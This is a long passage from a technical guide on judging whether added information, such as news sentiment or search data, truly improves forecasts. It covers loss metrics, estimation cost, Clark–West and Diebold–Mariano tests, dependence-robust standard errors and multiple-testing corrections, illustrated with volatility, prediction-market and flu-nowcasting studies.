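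A few bad cases can dominate an average QLIKE too. Lis, Ślepaczuk and Sakowski (2026), in *Information Flow and Market Risk*, forecast the volatility of eleven US stocks at three horizons, which makes 33 comparisons. Adding the VIX to a regression on past volatility and trading volume lowered the QLIKE in 18 of the 33, but raised the average at every horizon, by between 38 and 52 per cent. Adding measures of news sentiment lowered it in only two. (The target was a slow-moving one-year volatility estimate, which its own past predicts extremely well, so this was a hard test for any new information.)

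Some researchers compute QLIKE with the shorter formula ln h + v/h. This leaves the differences between models unchanged but alters the percentage gains, because the baseline's loss in the denominator is different. Lis and colleagues warn against mixing the shorter formula with the full one.

### Which metric to report

Environmental scientists have argued about which measure to use. Willmott and Matsuura (2005), in *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE)*, call the RMSE an inappropriate measure of average error because it depends on how much the errors vary in size as well as on their average size. An RMSE of 5 could mean that every error is 5, or that most are small and a few are very large. Chai and Draxler (2014), in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, defend the RMSE, particularly for normally distributed errors, and recommend using a combination of metrics.

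Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, argues that neither metric is better in general, because the choice depends on how the errors are distributed. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the model with the lowest RMSE makes the observed data most probable, but if they follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails, the model with the lowest MAE does. The debate is about two centuries old. In 1920 the statistician Ronald Fisher showed that squared error was optimal for normal errors, but he let the astronomer Arthur Eddington add in a footnote that absolute error often worked better in practice, because real observations include outliers.

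Willmott and Matsuura are right that the RMSE mixes two things, but that is a good reason to report it next to the MAE. *Mean absolute error and root mean square error*, an article on ocean forecasts, gives the exact relation:

RMSE² = MAE² + variance of the absolute errors

In the ten-day example, the baseline's MSE is 10.9, or 1.9² + 2.7², where 1.9 is the average miss size and 2.7 is the standard deviation of the miss sizes. With the news, the MSE is 5.6, or 1.95² + 1.35². The news left the average almost unchanged and halved the standard deviation. Those two changes describe its effect better than the percentage gain in either MAE or RMSE.

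Hodson is wary of routinely reporting both metrics, since readers may not know how to weigh them. A more serious danger is that an analyst can headline whichever metric looks better. Gneiting recommends telling forecasters in advance either which loss will be used to score them or which feature of the distribution to forecast, such as the mean. In the 2019 paper, Patton argues that when models are imperfect, naming the feature is not enough and forecasters need to know the exact loss. For a with-and-without test, the analyst should choose the main metric before seeing any results, preferably the one that better reflects the consequences of errors. The analyst should then train both models on the matching loss and report the other metric as a secondary result.

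## Can more information make a forecast worse?

More information can make a forecast worse when a model has to estimate from limited data how that information relates to the outcome. If the forecaster already knew the relationship exactly, extra information could never make the forecast worse.

### When the forecaster knows the true relationships

Suppose the forecaster knows the true relationships and wants the lowest expected squared error. Let B be the mean of the outcome Y given the smaller information set, and A its mean given the larger one. By the law of total variance,

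Var(Y | smaller set) = E[Var(Y | larger set) | smaller set] + Var(A | smaller set)

where E stands for the average. The left-hand side is the expected squared error of B. On the right, the first term is the expected squared error of A, and the second is a variance, which cannot be negative. Averaging over every situation the forecaster might face gives

MSE of B = MSE of A + average of (A − B)²

The information therefore lowers the MSE by exactly the average squared change it makes to the forecast. In the earlier example of worrying news, the best forecast of the spread moved from 120 basis points to 160 in one week out of five and to 110 in the others. The average squared change is 0.2 × 40² + 0.8 × 10² = 400, so the MSE falls from 3,600 to 3,200.

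If A and B are medians, more information cannot raise the expected absolute error either. The median given the larger information set has the lowest expected absolute error of all forecasts that can be made from that set, including B, which ignores the extra information. Holzmann and Eulert (2014) prove the general result in *The role of the information set for forecasting*. It covers means, medians and other quantiles, as long as the loss matches the feature being forecast. The expected losses are equal only if the two forecasts are always the same, as when the news changed the risk of a crisis but left the median spread at 100.

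The theorem applies to what Holzmann and Eulert call ideal forecasts. To extend their analysis to forecasts from fitted models, they have to assume that errors in the model's form and coefficients hardly affect the average loss, an assumption they describe as "rather strong".

Suppose an outcome has a variance of 1, market prices explain 20 per cent of that variance, and news explains a further 5 per cent. If the relationships are known, adding the news lowers the RMSE from √0.80 = 0.894 to √0.75 = 0.866, a gain of 3.2 per cent. This is the largest expected gain that any linear model could get from this news.

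### What estimation costs

Now suppose the analyst has to estimate the coefficient c on a news indicator from R past observations. To keep the algebra short, let the indicator have a mean of zero, a variance of s² and no correlation with the market series. The least-squares estimate of c misses the true value by an amount with a variance of about σ²/(R·s²), where σ² is the residual variance, the part of the outcome's variance that the augmented model can't explain. The forecast error then includes this miss multiplied by the indicator's current value, and the average square of that product is

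σ²/(R·s²) × s² = σ²/R

The indicator's own variance cancels. Each extra coefficient adds about σ²/R to the MSE, whether the indicator is useful or not.

With six news indicators, a residual variance of 0.75 and 100 observations, the cost is 6 × 0.75/100 = 0.045, nearly all of the 0.05 that the news contributes. With 60 observations it is 0.075, and the augmented model loses. (Both models must also estimate the coefficients they share, at a similar cost, which the table leaves out.)

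| Observations for fitting | Cost of six coefficients | MSE with news | RMSE gain over 0.894 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.075 | 0.825 | −1.6% |
| 90 | 0.050 | 0.800 | 0% |
| 100 | 0.045 | 0.795 | 0.3% |
| 250 | 0.018 | 0.768 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.0045 | 0.7545 | 2.9% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.750 | 3.2% |

The break-even rule follows directly. If k added indicators explain a further share v of the variance, they improve the forecast when

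v > k·σ²/R

On average, each indicator must explain at least 1/R of the variance that would otherwise remain, which is 1 per cent with 100 observations.

Clark and McCracken (2009) derive this rule in *Nested Forecast Model Comparisons* for a rolling window of R observations. For an expanding window that starts with R observations and produces P forecasts, estimation adds less error as data accumulate, so they multiply the right-hand side by ln(1 + P/R)/(P/R). This factor is 0.77 in the earlier replay, which started with 60 weeks and made 40 forecasts. The average error added by estimating coefficients for six indicators falls from 0.075 to 0.057, which is still more than the error their information removes.

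The simple form of the rule assumes linear models fitted by least squares, one-step-ahead forecasts, unpredictable errors with constant variance, and added indicators with small effects. It is also a large-sample approximation that slightly favours the larger model. If all the variables are jointly normal and the observations are independent, the expected MSE is proportional to σ²/(R − p − 2), where p is the number of predictors and σ² is the model's own residual variance. The models with two and eight predictors then break even at 100 observations instead of 90, since 0.80/96 = 0.75/90. Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, found a similar discrepancy in simulated data resembling US inflation. With R and P both at 100, one added predictor had to explain 14 per cent more variance than the rule implies for the forecasts to be equally accurate, and three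 added predictors had to explain 23 per cent more.

An analyst who can't get more data can still reduce k. Averaging the six indicators into one index reduces the loss in accuracy from estimation at 100 observations from 0.045 to about 0.008. The index would forecast better than the six separate indicators even if it kept only about a quarter of their predictive content. A forest of decision trees has no equivalent of k, so the analyst can only measure the loss by testing the model out of sample.

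Even with plenty of data, an indicator can make a forecast worse if its relationship to the outcome changes. If an analyst has estimated c perfectly but the true coefficient has weakened by the test period, the indicator still improves the forecast as long as the new coefficient is more than half the old one. Below half, the forecast responds too strongly to the indicator, and ignoring it would be better. If the coefficient changes sign but keeps its size, using the indicator raises the MSE by three times as much as it used to lower it.

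### Correcting for estimation noise

If a news source is useless, the augmented forecast is the baseline forecast plus noise, and its expected MSE is higher by the average square of that noise. Comparing the MSEs directly therefore puts the larger model at a disadvantage, and even equal MSEs would be weak evidence that the news has some predictive value.

Clark and West correct for this by using the gap between the two forecasts to estimate the noise. Let B and A now be the forecasts from the fitted baseline and augmented models. For each date,

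adjusted loss difference = (Y − B)² − [(Y − A)² − (A − B)²]

The analyst averages these values and divides the average by its standard error, which must allow for dependence when forecasts overlap. The analyst rejects the hypothesis that the news is useless at the 10 per cent level if the ratio is above 1.282, and at the 5 per cent level if it is above 1.645. The test is one-sided because only a positive difference is evidence that the news helps.

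Suppose the baseline's MSE is 1.00, the augmented model's is 1.01, and the mean squared gap between their forecasts is 0.05. The raw difference is −0.01, but the adjusted difference is 1.00 − (1.01 − 0.05) = +0.04. If the gaps are unrelated to the size of the errors, the adjusted difference has a standard error of about 0.045 with 100 forecasts and 0.022 with 400. The ratio of the difference to its standard error is then 0.9 with 100 forecasts, which is not significant at the 5 per cent level, and 1.8 with 400, which is.

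The thresholds come from the normal distribution, which the adjusted statistic follows only approximately. Clark and West have no formal proof that the approximation is safe, so they rely on numerical tables and simulations. They simulated 48 designs in which the added predictors were useless and counted how often a test at the nominal 10 per cent level wrongly rejected the hypothesis that they were useless. The median rejection rate was 8 per cent, and the rates for all 48 designs fell between 5 and 10 per cent. Without the adjustment, the median was 0.8 per cent.

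The unadjusted test gives very few false alarms, but it also misses real effects. In a design resembling monthly stock returns, with 120 observations for fitting and 360 forecasts, the added predictor truly explained about 5 per cent of the variance. The adjusted test detected this effect in 19 per cent of samples and the unadjusted test in 3 per cent.

### Why the test can favour information that made forecasts worse

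Multiplying out the squares gives a simpler formula:

adjusted loss difference = 2 × (Y − B) × (A − B)

The adjusted loss difference is positive whenever the news moves the forecast in the direction of the outcome, even if it moves the forecast much too far. If the baseline forecast is 100, the augmented forecast is 130 and the outcome is 110, the news doubles the error from 10 to 20, but the adjusted loss difference is still 2 × 10 × 30 = +600.

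The remedy for a forecast that moves too far is to move it only part of the way. If G is the mean squared gap, the weight on the augmented forecast that would have given the lowest MSE is

w = (MSE of B − MSE of A + G) / (2G)

In the worked case, w = 0.04/0.10 = 0.4, and a mixture of 40 per cent augmented forecast and 60 per cent baseline would have had an MSE of 0.992, lower than either model's. The adjusted difference is positive whenever w is above zero, but the augmented model has the lower MSE only if w is above one half. Between those values, the news is informative and the model that uses it is worse. (With known relationships, w would be exactly 1.)

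Clark and West forecast quarterly US GDP growth from 1985 to 2004, first from its previous value alone, then with four lags of an index of national economic activity added. With a rolling window, adding the index raised the MSE from 3.89 to 3.93. Yet the mean squared gap between the two forecasts (G) was just over 1, and the adjusted test gave a ratio of 2.07, strong evidence that the index has predictive content. These figures imply a w of about 0.48. A plain average of the two forecasts, which needs no estimated weight, would have had an MSE of about 3.65 (the average of the two MSEs minus a quarter of G), 6 per cent below the baseline.

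Some predictors still fail the test after the adjustment. Clark and West also added the dividend–price ratio to a constant forecast of monthly US stock returns. Over 492 months, the MSE rose from 18.92 to 19.57 with a rolling window, and the adjusted ratio was 0.04. With an expanding window, the adjusted ratio was 1.17, still below the critical value of 1.282.

All of this depends on squared errors, and the Clark–West test appears to have no standard counterpart for the MAE. According to *A Novel Approach to Predictive Accuracy Testing in Nested Environments* (2020), most test statistics in this literature use differences in MSE. Part of the difficulty is that an absolute error doesn't split into neat terms. Small, unrelated noise in the forecast raises the MAE by roughly G times the height of the error distribution at zero, which the analyst would have to estimate. For normal errors, the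 MAE and RMSE rise by the same percentage. For Laplace errors, the MAE's percentage rise is about twice the RMSE's, so subtracting a fixed share of G would not work for every target.

### Useful information or a more accurate model?

A null hypothesis is the claim a researcher tries to reject with a test. In the Clark–West test, as in much of Clark and McCracken's work, the null is that the added information has no predictive content in the population, meaning its true coefficients are all zero. Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, proposed a different null, that the two forecasts are equally accurate as estimated, including their estimation noise. For squared error, the population null corresponds to an expected w of about zero, while equal accuracy on average corresponds to a w of one half.

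An analyst should test the population null to find out whether newspapers contain information that market prices lack, and test for equal accuracy to choose which model to run next month. Giacomini and White argued in a 2003 draft that existing tests were not necessarily useful for choosing a model.

Their own method refits both models on a rolling window of fixed length, so estimation error never disappears, however long the test period is. The analyst divides the average loss difference by its standard error and compares the ratio with the usual two-sided normal thresholds, since either model might be better. The method works with absolute or squared error, and the models need not be linear. It does not allow an expanding window, because the coefficients would converge over time and their estimation error would disappear. It therefore does not strictly cover the study by Ortiz and colleagues,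 which uses expanding windows.

Giacomini and White also test whether current conditions predict which forecast will be more accurate. If news helps only when the VIX is high, the models with and without news might be equally accurate on average, even though the news model is more accurate at those times. In that case, Giacomini and White suggest using current information to predict which forecast will have the lower loss, then using that forecast.

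Clark and McCracken's 2010 simulations show how much the choice of null matters. They calculated the same statistic each time, the average difference in squared errors divided by its standard error, and compared it with three different thresholds. The forecasts came from rolling windows, and the tests were one-sided with a nominal level of 10 per cent. The table gives the share of samples in which each test favoured the larger model:

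| True situation | Threshold for the population null | Threshold for equal accuracy (simulated) | Threshold for equal accuracy (normal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added predictors useless | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Predictors useful, but forecasts equally accurate | 14–80% | 10–11% | 7–8% |
| Larger model more accurate | 72% | 40% | 33% |

The figures are medians across sample sizes, except for the range of 14–80 per cent, which covers all the designs. In the middle row, rejecting the population null is correct because the predictors do have predictive content. But an analyst who switched models because of the rejection would gain nothing on average. The simulated thresholds in the middle column come from a method by Clark and McCracken that also works with expanding windows, though only for linear models.

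The Giacomini–White approach also has problems. Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, prove that two different forecasts have the same expected squared error on a given date only if the true mean of the outcome is exactly halfway between them. For this to hold on every date, next week's spread would have to depend on the analyst's own estimation errors, which makes no sense. The forecasts can still be equally accurate on average, but successive loss differences are then correlated, and the simple standard error can be wrong. McCracken (2019), in a note also called *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, found in simulations that the tests can be accurate in large enough samples. But McCracken (2020), in *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability*, gives a counterexample in which the test statistic grows without limit even though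 the null is true. Giacomini and White's question is still the right one for choosing a model, but their normal thresholds are less dependable than their popularity suggests.

### A less accurate forecast that still helps

The weight w is also useful when neither information set contains the other. One forecast encompasses a second if the second has zero weight in the best mixture of the two, and Clark and West note that their test is closely related to tests of encompassing. The formula for w shows that adding a less accurate forecast to the mixture improves on the more accurate one alone whenever the difference between their MSEs is smaller than the mean squared gap between the forecasts. A second forecast can therefore be much less accurate and still be useful if it makes different mistakes.

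*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports a good example from the investment firm Bridgewater. The firm's system uses a language model to search the news and estimate the probability of an event. It makes several independent forecasts, searches again to resolve differences between them, and then moves the result away from 50 per cent, because language models' estimates tend to be too close to it. The comparison forecast is the price on a prediction market, where traders buy contracts that pay a fixed sum if the event happens, so the price can be read as a probability.

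The test used 322 markets on politics, economics and technology that closed between 2 April and 23 May 2025. Alur and colleagues asked about each market on five dates, which made 1,610 questions. The measure was the Brier score, the MSE of a probability forecast when the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster | 0.126 |
| Market price | 0.111 |
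| Weighted combination | 0.106 |

The best combination gave the system a weight of 0.33, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.12 to 0.47. Alur and colleagues scored each question with weights fitted to the other questions, so the combination's Brier score of 0.106 is out-of-sample. It is about 4 per cent below the market's score, or 2 per cent in terms of RMSE. The scores and the weight together imply a mean squared gap of about 0.045 between the system's and the market's forecasts, so they typically differed by about 20 percentage points. A weaker forecast can improve the combination if its Brier score is worse by less than this mean squared gap, and the system's was only 0.015 worse than the market's.

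On a smaller set of 76 questions from another benchmark, the system beat the market this time, scoring 0.075 to the market's 0.097. The best weight on the system was estimated at 0.87, but the combination scored 0.079, worse than the system alone. Estimating even one weight can therefore add more error than it removes. The market price was still useful, because the system had already received it as an input and scored 0.085 without it.

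The evidence for the successful combination has two weaknesses. Five questions about one market share a single outcome, so the 1,610 questions provide far less evidence than 1,610 independent questions would, and the interval for the weight is too narrow if the calculation treated them as independent. The weight also doesn't prove that the system added information that traders lacked. If market prices were too extreme, mixing them with almost any more moderate forecast would have lowered the Brier score. Comparing the combination with a recalibrated market price would help separate these two explanations.

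The main test was also retrospective, which leaves some risk that search results revealed the outcomes. In a later test on live markets in August 2025, the system scored 0.100 against the market's 0.111, but only 64 markets had closed by then, too few to establish which was more accurate. Alur and colleagues reported no combined forecast for those markets, so the live test could not confirm that the system adds information to the market price.

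## How can a real gain be told from chance?

To tell a real gain from chance, an analyst compares the average gain per forecast with how much that average would vary by luck. The calculation is easy to get wrong because errors on neighbouring dates are similar and analysts often report the best of many comparisons.

### A test built from loss differences

The usual test comes from Diebold and Mariano (1995). It starts with the loss difference for each date (baseline minus augmented). Here are eight made-up weeks, with errors in basis points:

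| Week | Absolute error, baseline | Absolute error, with news | Difference in absolute errors | Difference in squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 20 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 | −5 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 24 |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −3 |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Average | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Standard deviation | | | 1.20 | 10.70 |

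The news lowers the MAE by 12.5 per cent and the RMSE by 18 per cent. If the weeks are independent, the standard error of each average difference is its standard deviation divided by √8, which is 0.42 for absolute errors and 3.78 for squared errors. Then

test statistic = average loss difference / standard error

This gives 1.18 for absolute errors and 1.72 for squared errors. With eight observations, the statistic has to exceed 2.36 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so luck could explain either gain. The 95 per cent interval for the reduction in MAE is 0.5 ± 2.36 × 0.42, or from −0.5 to 1.5 basis points. As a share of the baseline's MAE of 4, that is a gain of anywhere from −12.5 to 37.5 per cent. (This is a rough interval, because it treats the baseline's MAE as known.)

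Working with differences matters because both models tend to miss badly in the same weeks. Treating the two columns of errors as separate samples would give a standard error of 0.78, nearly twice as large as the one from the differences.

Hansen and Timmermann (2015) credit the test's popularity to its simplicity and the wide range of losses it can handle. But Diebold (2015), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, objects to how researchers have used it. The test was meant to compare forecasts, whereas much of the later literature compares models by simulating forecasts of past data. Diebold argues that simpler and more compelling methods, which use the full sample, are available for comparing models.

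This criticism applies to most with-and-without tests. An analyst who wants to know whether news contains any information can test its coefficient on all 100 weeks instead of on 40 forecasts. But a forest of decision trees has no such coefficient, and a debt office deciding whether to pay for a news feed cares how accurate its forecasts would have been. The Diebold–Mariano calculation is still reasonable in those cases, as long as the analyst remembers that estimation noise counts against the larger model.

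### Why thousands of rows may be a few dozen observations

If the eight weeks above repeated themselves twice more, the 24 weeks would give a test statistic of 2.14 for absolute errors, just above the threshold of 2.07. But this assumes that every week is a separate piece of evidence. When loss differences are correlated over time, n dates are worth only about

effective number = n / (1 + 2ρ₁ + 2ρ₂ + …)

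independent ones, where ρₖ is the correlation between loss differences k dates apart. If the correlation is 0.9 from one day to the next and fades geometrically, 1,000 days are worth about 53. The true standard error is then more than four times the one that assumes independence.

Overlapping forecasts are a common cause of correlated errors. A four-week-ahead forecast made this week and another made next week share three weeks, so one unexpected event can cause errors in four weekly forecasts in a row.

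Smoothing the data has a similar effect. The test period in the sovereign-risk study by Ortiz and colleagues contains only about 58 non-overlapping 28-day smoothing windows, even though it has tens of thousands of daily rows across 42 countries. The gap they left between fitting and testing data doesn't make the test errors independent of each other.

58 is only a rough guide to the effective number of observations. The smoothing puts most of its weight on the latest week, so if the raw daily values were independent, the smoothed series would be equivalent to about 130 independent observations. However, spreads move slowly and neither information set includes the spread's own past, so a model whose forecast is far too low today will probably still be too low next month. This could make the effective number much smaller than 58.

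Countries also share shocks. If the loss differences of N countries have an average correlation of ρ with each other, the countries are worth

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 42 countries are worth about three, and adding more countries could never raise the number above 3.3. A simple remedy is to average the loss differences across countries for each date and test the resulting single series.

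Ortiz and colleagues give no standard errors or intervals in their table of forecast gains, so a reader can't tell from it how much of an 18 per cent gain could be luck, though the gain may well be real. They do allow for both kinds of dependence in their later regressions, which measure how spreads respond to crises. They also check 16 predictions about those crises by resampling the 42 countries 1,000 times. Neither exercise tests the forecast gain. Resampling countries would be a poor way to test it, because every resample would contain the same dates and the same global shocks. All fifteen models improved, but they forecast the same outcomes from the same news, so their improvements are not separate confirmations.

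### Standard errors and intervals that allow for dependence

An autocorrelation-robust standard error replaces the ordinary variance with one that includes the correlation between dates:

variance of the average = (γ₀ + 2w₁γ₁ + 2w₂γ₂ + … + 2w_Lγ_L) / n

γ₀ is the variance of the loss differences, γₖ is the covariance between loss differences k dates apart, wₖ is the weight on lag k, and L is the number of lags included. The standard error is the square root of the result.

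Diebold and Mariano originally gave full weight to every lag up to one less than the horizon, because the errors of good h-step forecasts should be unrelated once they no longer overlap. But Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) show in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* that, in small samples, the variance estimated this way is often negative for forecasts more than one step ahead.

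The eight-week example has this problem. For absolute errors, γ₀ is 1.25 and γ₁ is −0.78, both calculated by dividing by eight. If these were two-week-ahead forecasts, the sum in brackets would be 1.25 − 1.56 = −0.31, which is impossible for a variance. The Newey–West method uses declining weights, wₖ = 1 − k/(L + 1), which rule out a negative result. With one lag, the sum becomes 0.47, which is a possible variance, but eight weeks are far too few to estimate it well.

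The choice of L matters more than the choice of weights. Too few lags leave out real dependence and make the standard error too small, while too many make it erratic. The forecast horizon is a poor guide to L when the target is smoothed, because the dependence lasts longer than the horizon. Some correlations fade too slowly for any modest number of lags to capture. Kruse, Leschinski and Will (2016), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy under Long Memory*, extend the test to this case and apply it to volatility forecasts.

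A block bootstrap gives an interval for the percentage gain itself, by resampling stretches of the test period:

1. For each date, keep the losses of both models together, including those for every country.
2. Divide the test period into blocks of consecutive dates, long enough to contain most of the dependence.
3. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, until the new series is as long as the original.
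4. Calculate both models' MAE or RMSE on the new series, and the percentage gain.
5. Repeat several thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of the gains is the interval.

This method accounts for uncertainty in both the baseline's error and the difference. In the sovereign-risk study, 28-day blocks would give about 58 to draw from. Three-month blocks would preserve more of the dependence but give only 18, so the interval would be less reliable.

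The interval covers luck in the test period but not in fitting the models, because the forecasts stay the same in every resample. Clark and McCracken describe a different bootstrap for testing whether the added predictors are useless in a linear model. The analyst fits the baseline to the full sample and keeps its fitted values, then multiplies each of the larger model's residuals by a random number from a normal distribution and adds the results to the fitted values. Longer horizons need an extra step to preserve the correlation between residuals. The added predictors are useless by construction for forecasting these artificial outcomes. The analyst reruns the out-of-sample test on many such series and counts how often the test statistic is as large as the one from the real data.

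### The best of many comparisons

Six news indicators, five models, three horizons, two metrics and two window lengths make 360 possible comparisons. If the news is useless and each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, 18 of the 360 will look significant on average. Picking the largest test statistic is even more misleading, because among 100 independent tests of useless information, the largest averages about 2.5, well above the usual large-sample threshold of 1.96.

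Halbert White's "reality check", published in 2000, tests whether the best of many versions really beats the baseline. Suppose the best of the 360 versions lowers the MAE by 0.5 basis points. The analyst resamples blocks of dates, using the same dates for every version, and calculates each version's average loss difference from the baseline. The analyst then subtracts that version's average in the original data, which simulates the case where no version is better than the baseline. The largest of the 360 results in each resample is a gain that luck alone could have produced. If it exceeds 0.5 in more than 5 per cent of resamples, the best version's gain could easily be luck.

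The method uses the same resampled dates for every version, so it accounts for similarities between them. The gain needed to stand out from chance is smaller for near-copies of one model than for 360 unrelated models. But the list must include every version the analyst tried, even abandoned ones, and few readers can check that.

An analyst may instead want to know which of the comparisons show a real difference. Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the results called significant. Each comparison has a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real difference. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/m, and calls every result up to that rank significant.

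For example, ten tests might give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.03, with the other six above 0.05. The Benjamini–Hochberg limits for the four smallest are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, so three results pass. Only one would pass under an older, stricter correction that divides 0.05 by the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. A variant by Benjamini and Yekutieli holds for any dependence, but with several hundred tests its limits are about one-seventh as large.

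### Eleven stocks and 792 tests

Lis and colleagues' study of stock volatility shows how much these corrections can matter. It uses data from 2000 to 2022 and forecasts volatility 1, 5 and 22 trading days ahead. The baseline is a linear regression with ten predictors, five from the stock's past volatility and five from its trading volume.

The matched news model adds fifteen predictors based on about 360,000 *New York Times* articles. The language model ModernFinBERT estimates how likely each article is to be bullish, bearish or neutral. Lis and colleagues turn these probabilities into daily measures of the tone of the news, its strength and the classifier's uncertainty, and also include the number of articles as a predictor. Every stock gets the same news series.

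Lis and colleagues compared ten alternative models with the baseline in each of the 33 combinations of stock and horizon. They did this with both QLIKE and squared error, for a total of 660 Diebold–Mariano tests. They also ran 132 Clark–West tests of the linear models with added information, and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to all 792 tests together.

Adding news lowered the QLIKE in only 2 of the 33 cases and raised its average by 53, 84 and 37 per cent at the three horizons. The number of significant results depended heavily on how many lags the standard error included:

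| Fitting window | Lags (days) | News significantly better | News significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding | 1, 5 or 22 | 2 of 33 | 30 of 33 |
| Expanding | 252 to 273 | 0 of 33 | 3 of 33 |
| Rolling | 1, 5 or 22 | 0 of 33 | 29 of 33 |
| Rolling | 252 to 273 | 0 of 33 | 24 of 33 |

The two favourable results were for Johnson & Johnson and JPMorgan at the 22-day horizon. With the shorter lags, their test statistics were 5.1 and 4.4. If the standard error were right, a value of 5.1 would occur by chance less than once in a million tests. But neither result was significant with the longer lags.

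The longer lags are necessary because the target is unusual. Lis and colleagues measure each day's volatility from the previous 252 trading days, about a year, and then average these daily values over the forecast horizon. Successive targets therefore share nearly all their data, and errors can stay similar for months. The 5,109 forecasts for Johnson & Johnson at the 22-day horizon cover only about 20 separate years.

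The longer lags also removed 27 of the 30 unfavourable results with an expanding window, so in most cases the study doesn't establish that news made those forecasts worse either. The evidence of harm is stronger with a rolling window, where the news model's 25 coefficients and intercept were estimated from 252 days of data. Even then, only 6 of the 24 unfavourable results remain significant after the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction.

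With the shorter lags, the Clark–West tests favoured news in 13 of the 33 cases. Those tests measure predictive content, not accuracy, so they don't contradict the QLIKE results.

With this correction, adding an obviously bad model to a study can make its other findings look more significant. One combination model performed so badly that many of its 66 tests had tiny p-values. Those results take the first ranks in the list and push the others further down, where the limits are looser. Lis and colleagues point out this problem, but they kept the model because it was in their original plan.

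The findings apply to a narrow question and might differ for the volatility of the next few days alone. The news was about the market as a whole, not individual companies. The classifier was also noisy, with labels that matched another language model's for only 58 per cent of a sample of 2,700 texts. Lis and colleagues refitted the models only five times, and they chose companies that are large today, which leaves out those that failed or shrank.

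### Gains that come and go

A gain can be real in one period and absent in the next. Lis and colleagues divide each stock's test period into five consecutive blocks, which makes it possible to see when news helped at the 22-day horizon with an expanding window. Positive numbers are reductions in QLIKE, in thousandths:

| Block | Stocks for which news helped | Johnson & Johnson | JPMorgan |
|---|---|---|---|
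| 1 | 2 of 11 | +44.6 | +16.0 |
| 2 | 4 of 11 | +0.3 | +0.05 |
| 3 | 2 of 11 | −1.0 | +0.05 |
| 4 | 6 of 11 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| 5 | 9 of 11 | −0.1 | +1.0 |

All of Johnson & Johnson's gain came from the first block, roughly the four years from August 2002. Over the other four blocks combined, news made the company's forecasts slightly worse. The first block also accounted for 95 per cent of JPMorgan's gain. The models for that block were trained on only 337 days of data, so the two favourable results may be due more to unstable coefficients than to news.

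By the last block, adding news improved the forecasts for nine of the eleven stocks. The longer history may have made the coefficients more reliable, or the news measures may have happened to work better in the final years. Because the stocks share the same news and many of the same market shocks, these nine improvements are much weaker evidence than nine independent ones would be.

Clark and McCracken describe the simple precaution of running two separate out-of-sample tests. In an earlier study with data from 1958 to 2004, they used 1977–1989 as one test period and 1990–2003 as the other. They call comparing the two results by eye an "ocular test".

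A running total of the loss differences shows in more detail when the gains occurred. But a running total of pure noise can also rise for long stretches, so a convincing slope isn't enough to show a real gain.

The fluctuation test, which Giacomini and Rossi introduced in 2010, helps to separate real changes from this wandering. The analyst averages the loss differences over a moving window of m dates and calculates, for each position of the window,

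F = average loss difference in the window / (s/√m)

where s² is the bracketed sum from the robust variance formula, estimated over the whole test period. The largest value of F, ignoring its sign, must then exceed a critical value that allows for the search across many windows. If the window covers 30 per cent of the test period, the critical value at the 5 per cent level is about 3.0 instead of 1.96. The main version of the test requires models fitted on a fixed or rolling window.

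A significant result means that one model was more accurate for part of the test period, but a forecaster also needs to recognise when such a period has returned. In the volatility study by Lis and colleagues, news lowered the QLIKE in 10 of the 33 cases on high-volatility days and in 2 of 33 on calmer days. They identified the high-volatility days from the full sample, including data from later years, so a forecaster at the time could not have used the same labels to decide when to rely on the news.

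## Does the gain come from the information, or from a weak baseline or a larger model?

A percentage improvement may come from the added information, but a weak baseline or a larger, better-trained model can produce one just as large. To separate these causes, analysts can strengthen the baseline, give both models the same design and tuning, and check whether replacing the new information with useless data produces a similar gain.

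### How a poor baseline inflates a gain

US health authorities publish the percentage of doctor visits that involve flu-like illness, but the figures arrive at least a week late. Preis and Moat (2014), in *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, estimated each week's figure before its release. Their baseline used past flu figures, and their augmented model added the current week's volume of flu-related Google searches. The data ran from January 2010 to September 2013. They refitted both models every week on a sliding window of the latest 4, 8, 16 or 32 weeks. Errors are in percentage points of doctor visits:

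| Training window | Median absolute error, baseline | Median absolute error, with searches | Fall in median | Fall in MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0.137 | 0.082 | 40% | 52.7% |
| 8 weeks | 0.094 | 0.069 | 27% | not given |
| 16 weeks | 0.095 | 0.075 | 21% | 21.3% |
| 32 weeks | 0.095 | 0.067 | 29% | 16.0% |

The search data were the same in every row, yet the MAE gain was more than three times as large with 4 weeks of training data as with 32. Four weeks are far too few to learn how flu rises and falls, so the baseline did badly. The model with searches was also least accurate with that window, so choosing the window with the largest gain would mean choosing the worst version of both models. At four weeks, the MAE fell by more than the median error, which suggests that the baseline made some very large errors that the searches prevented.

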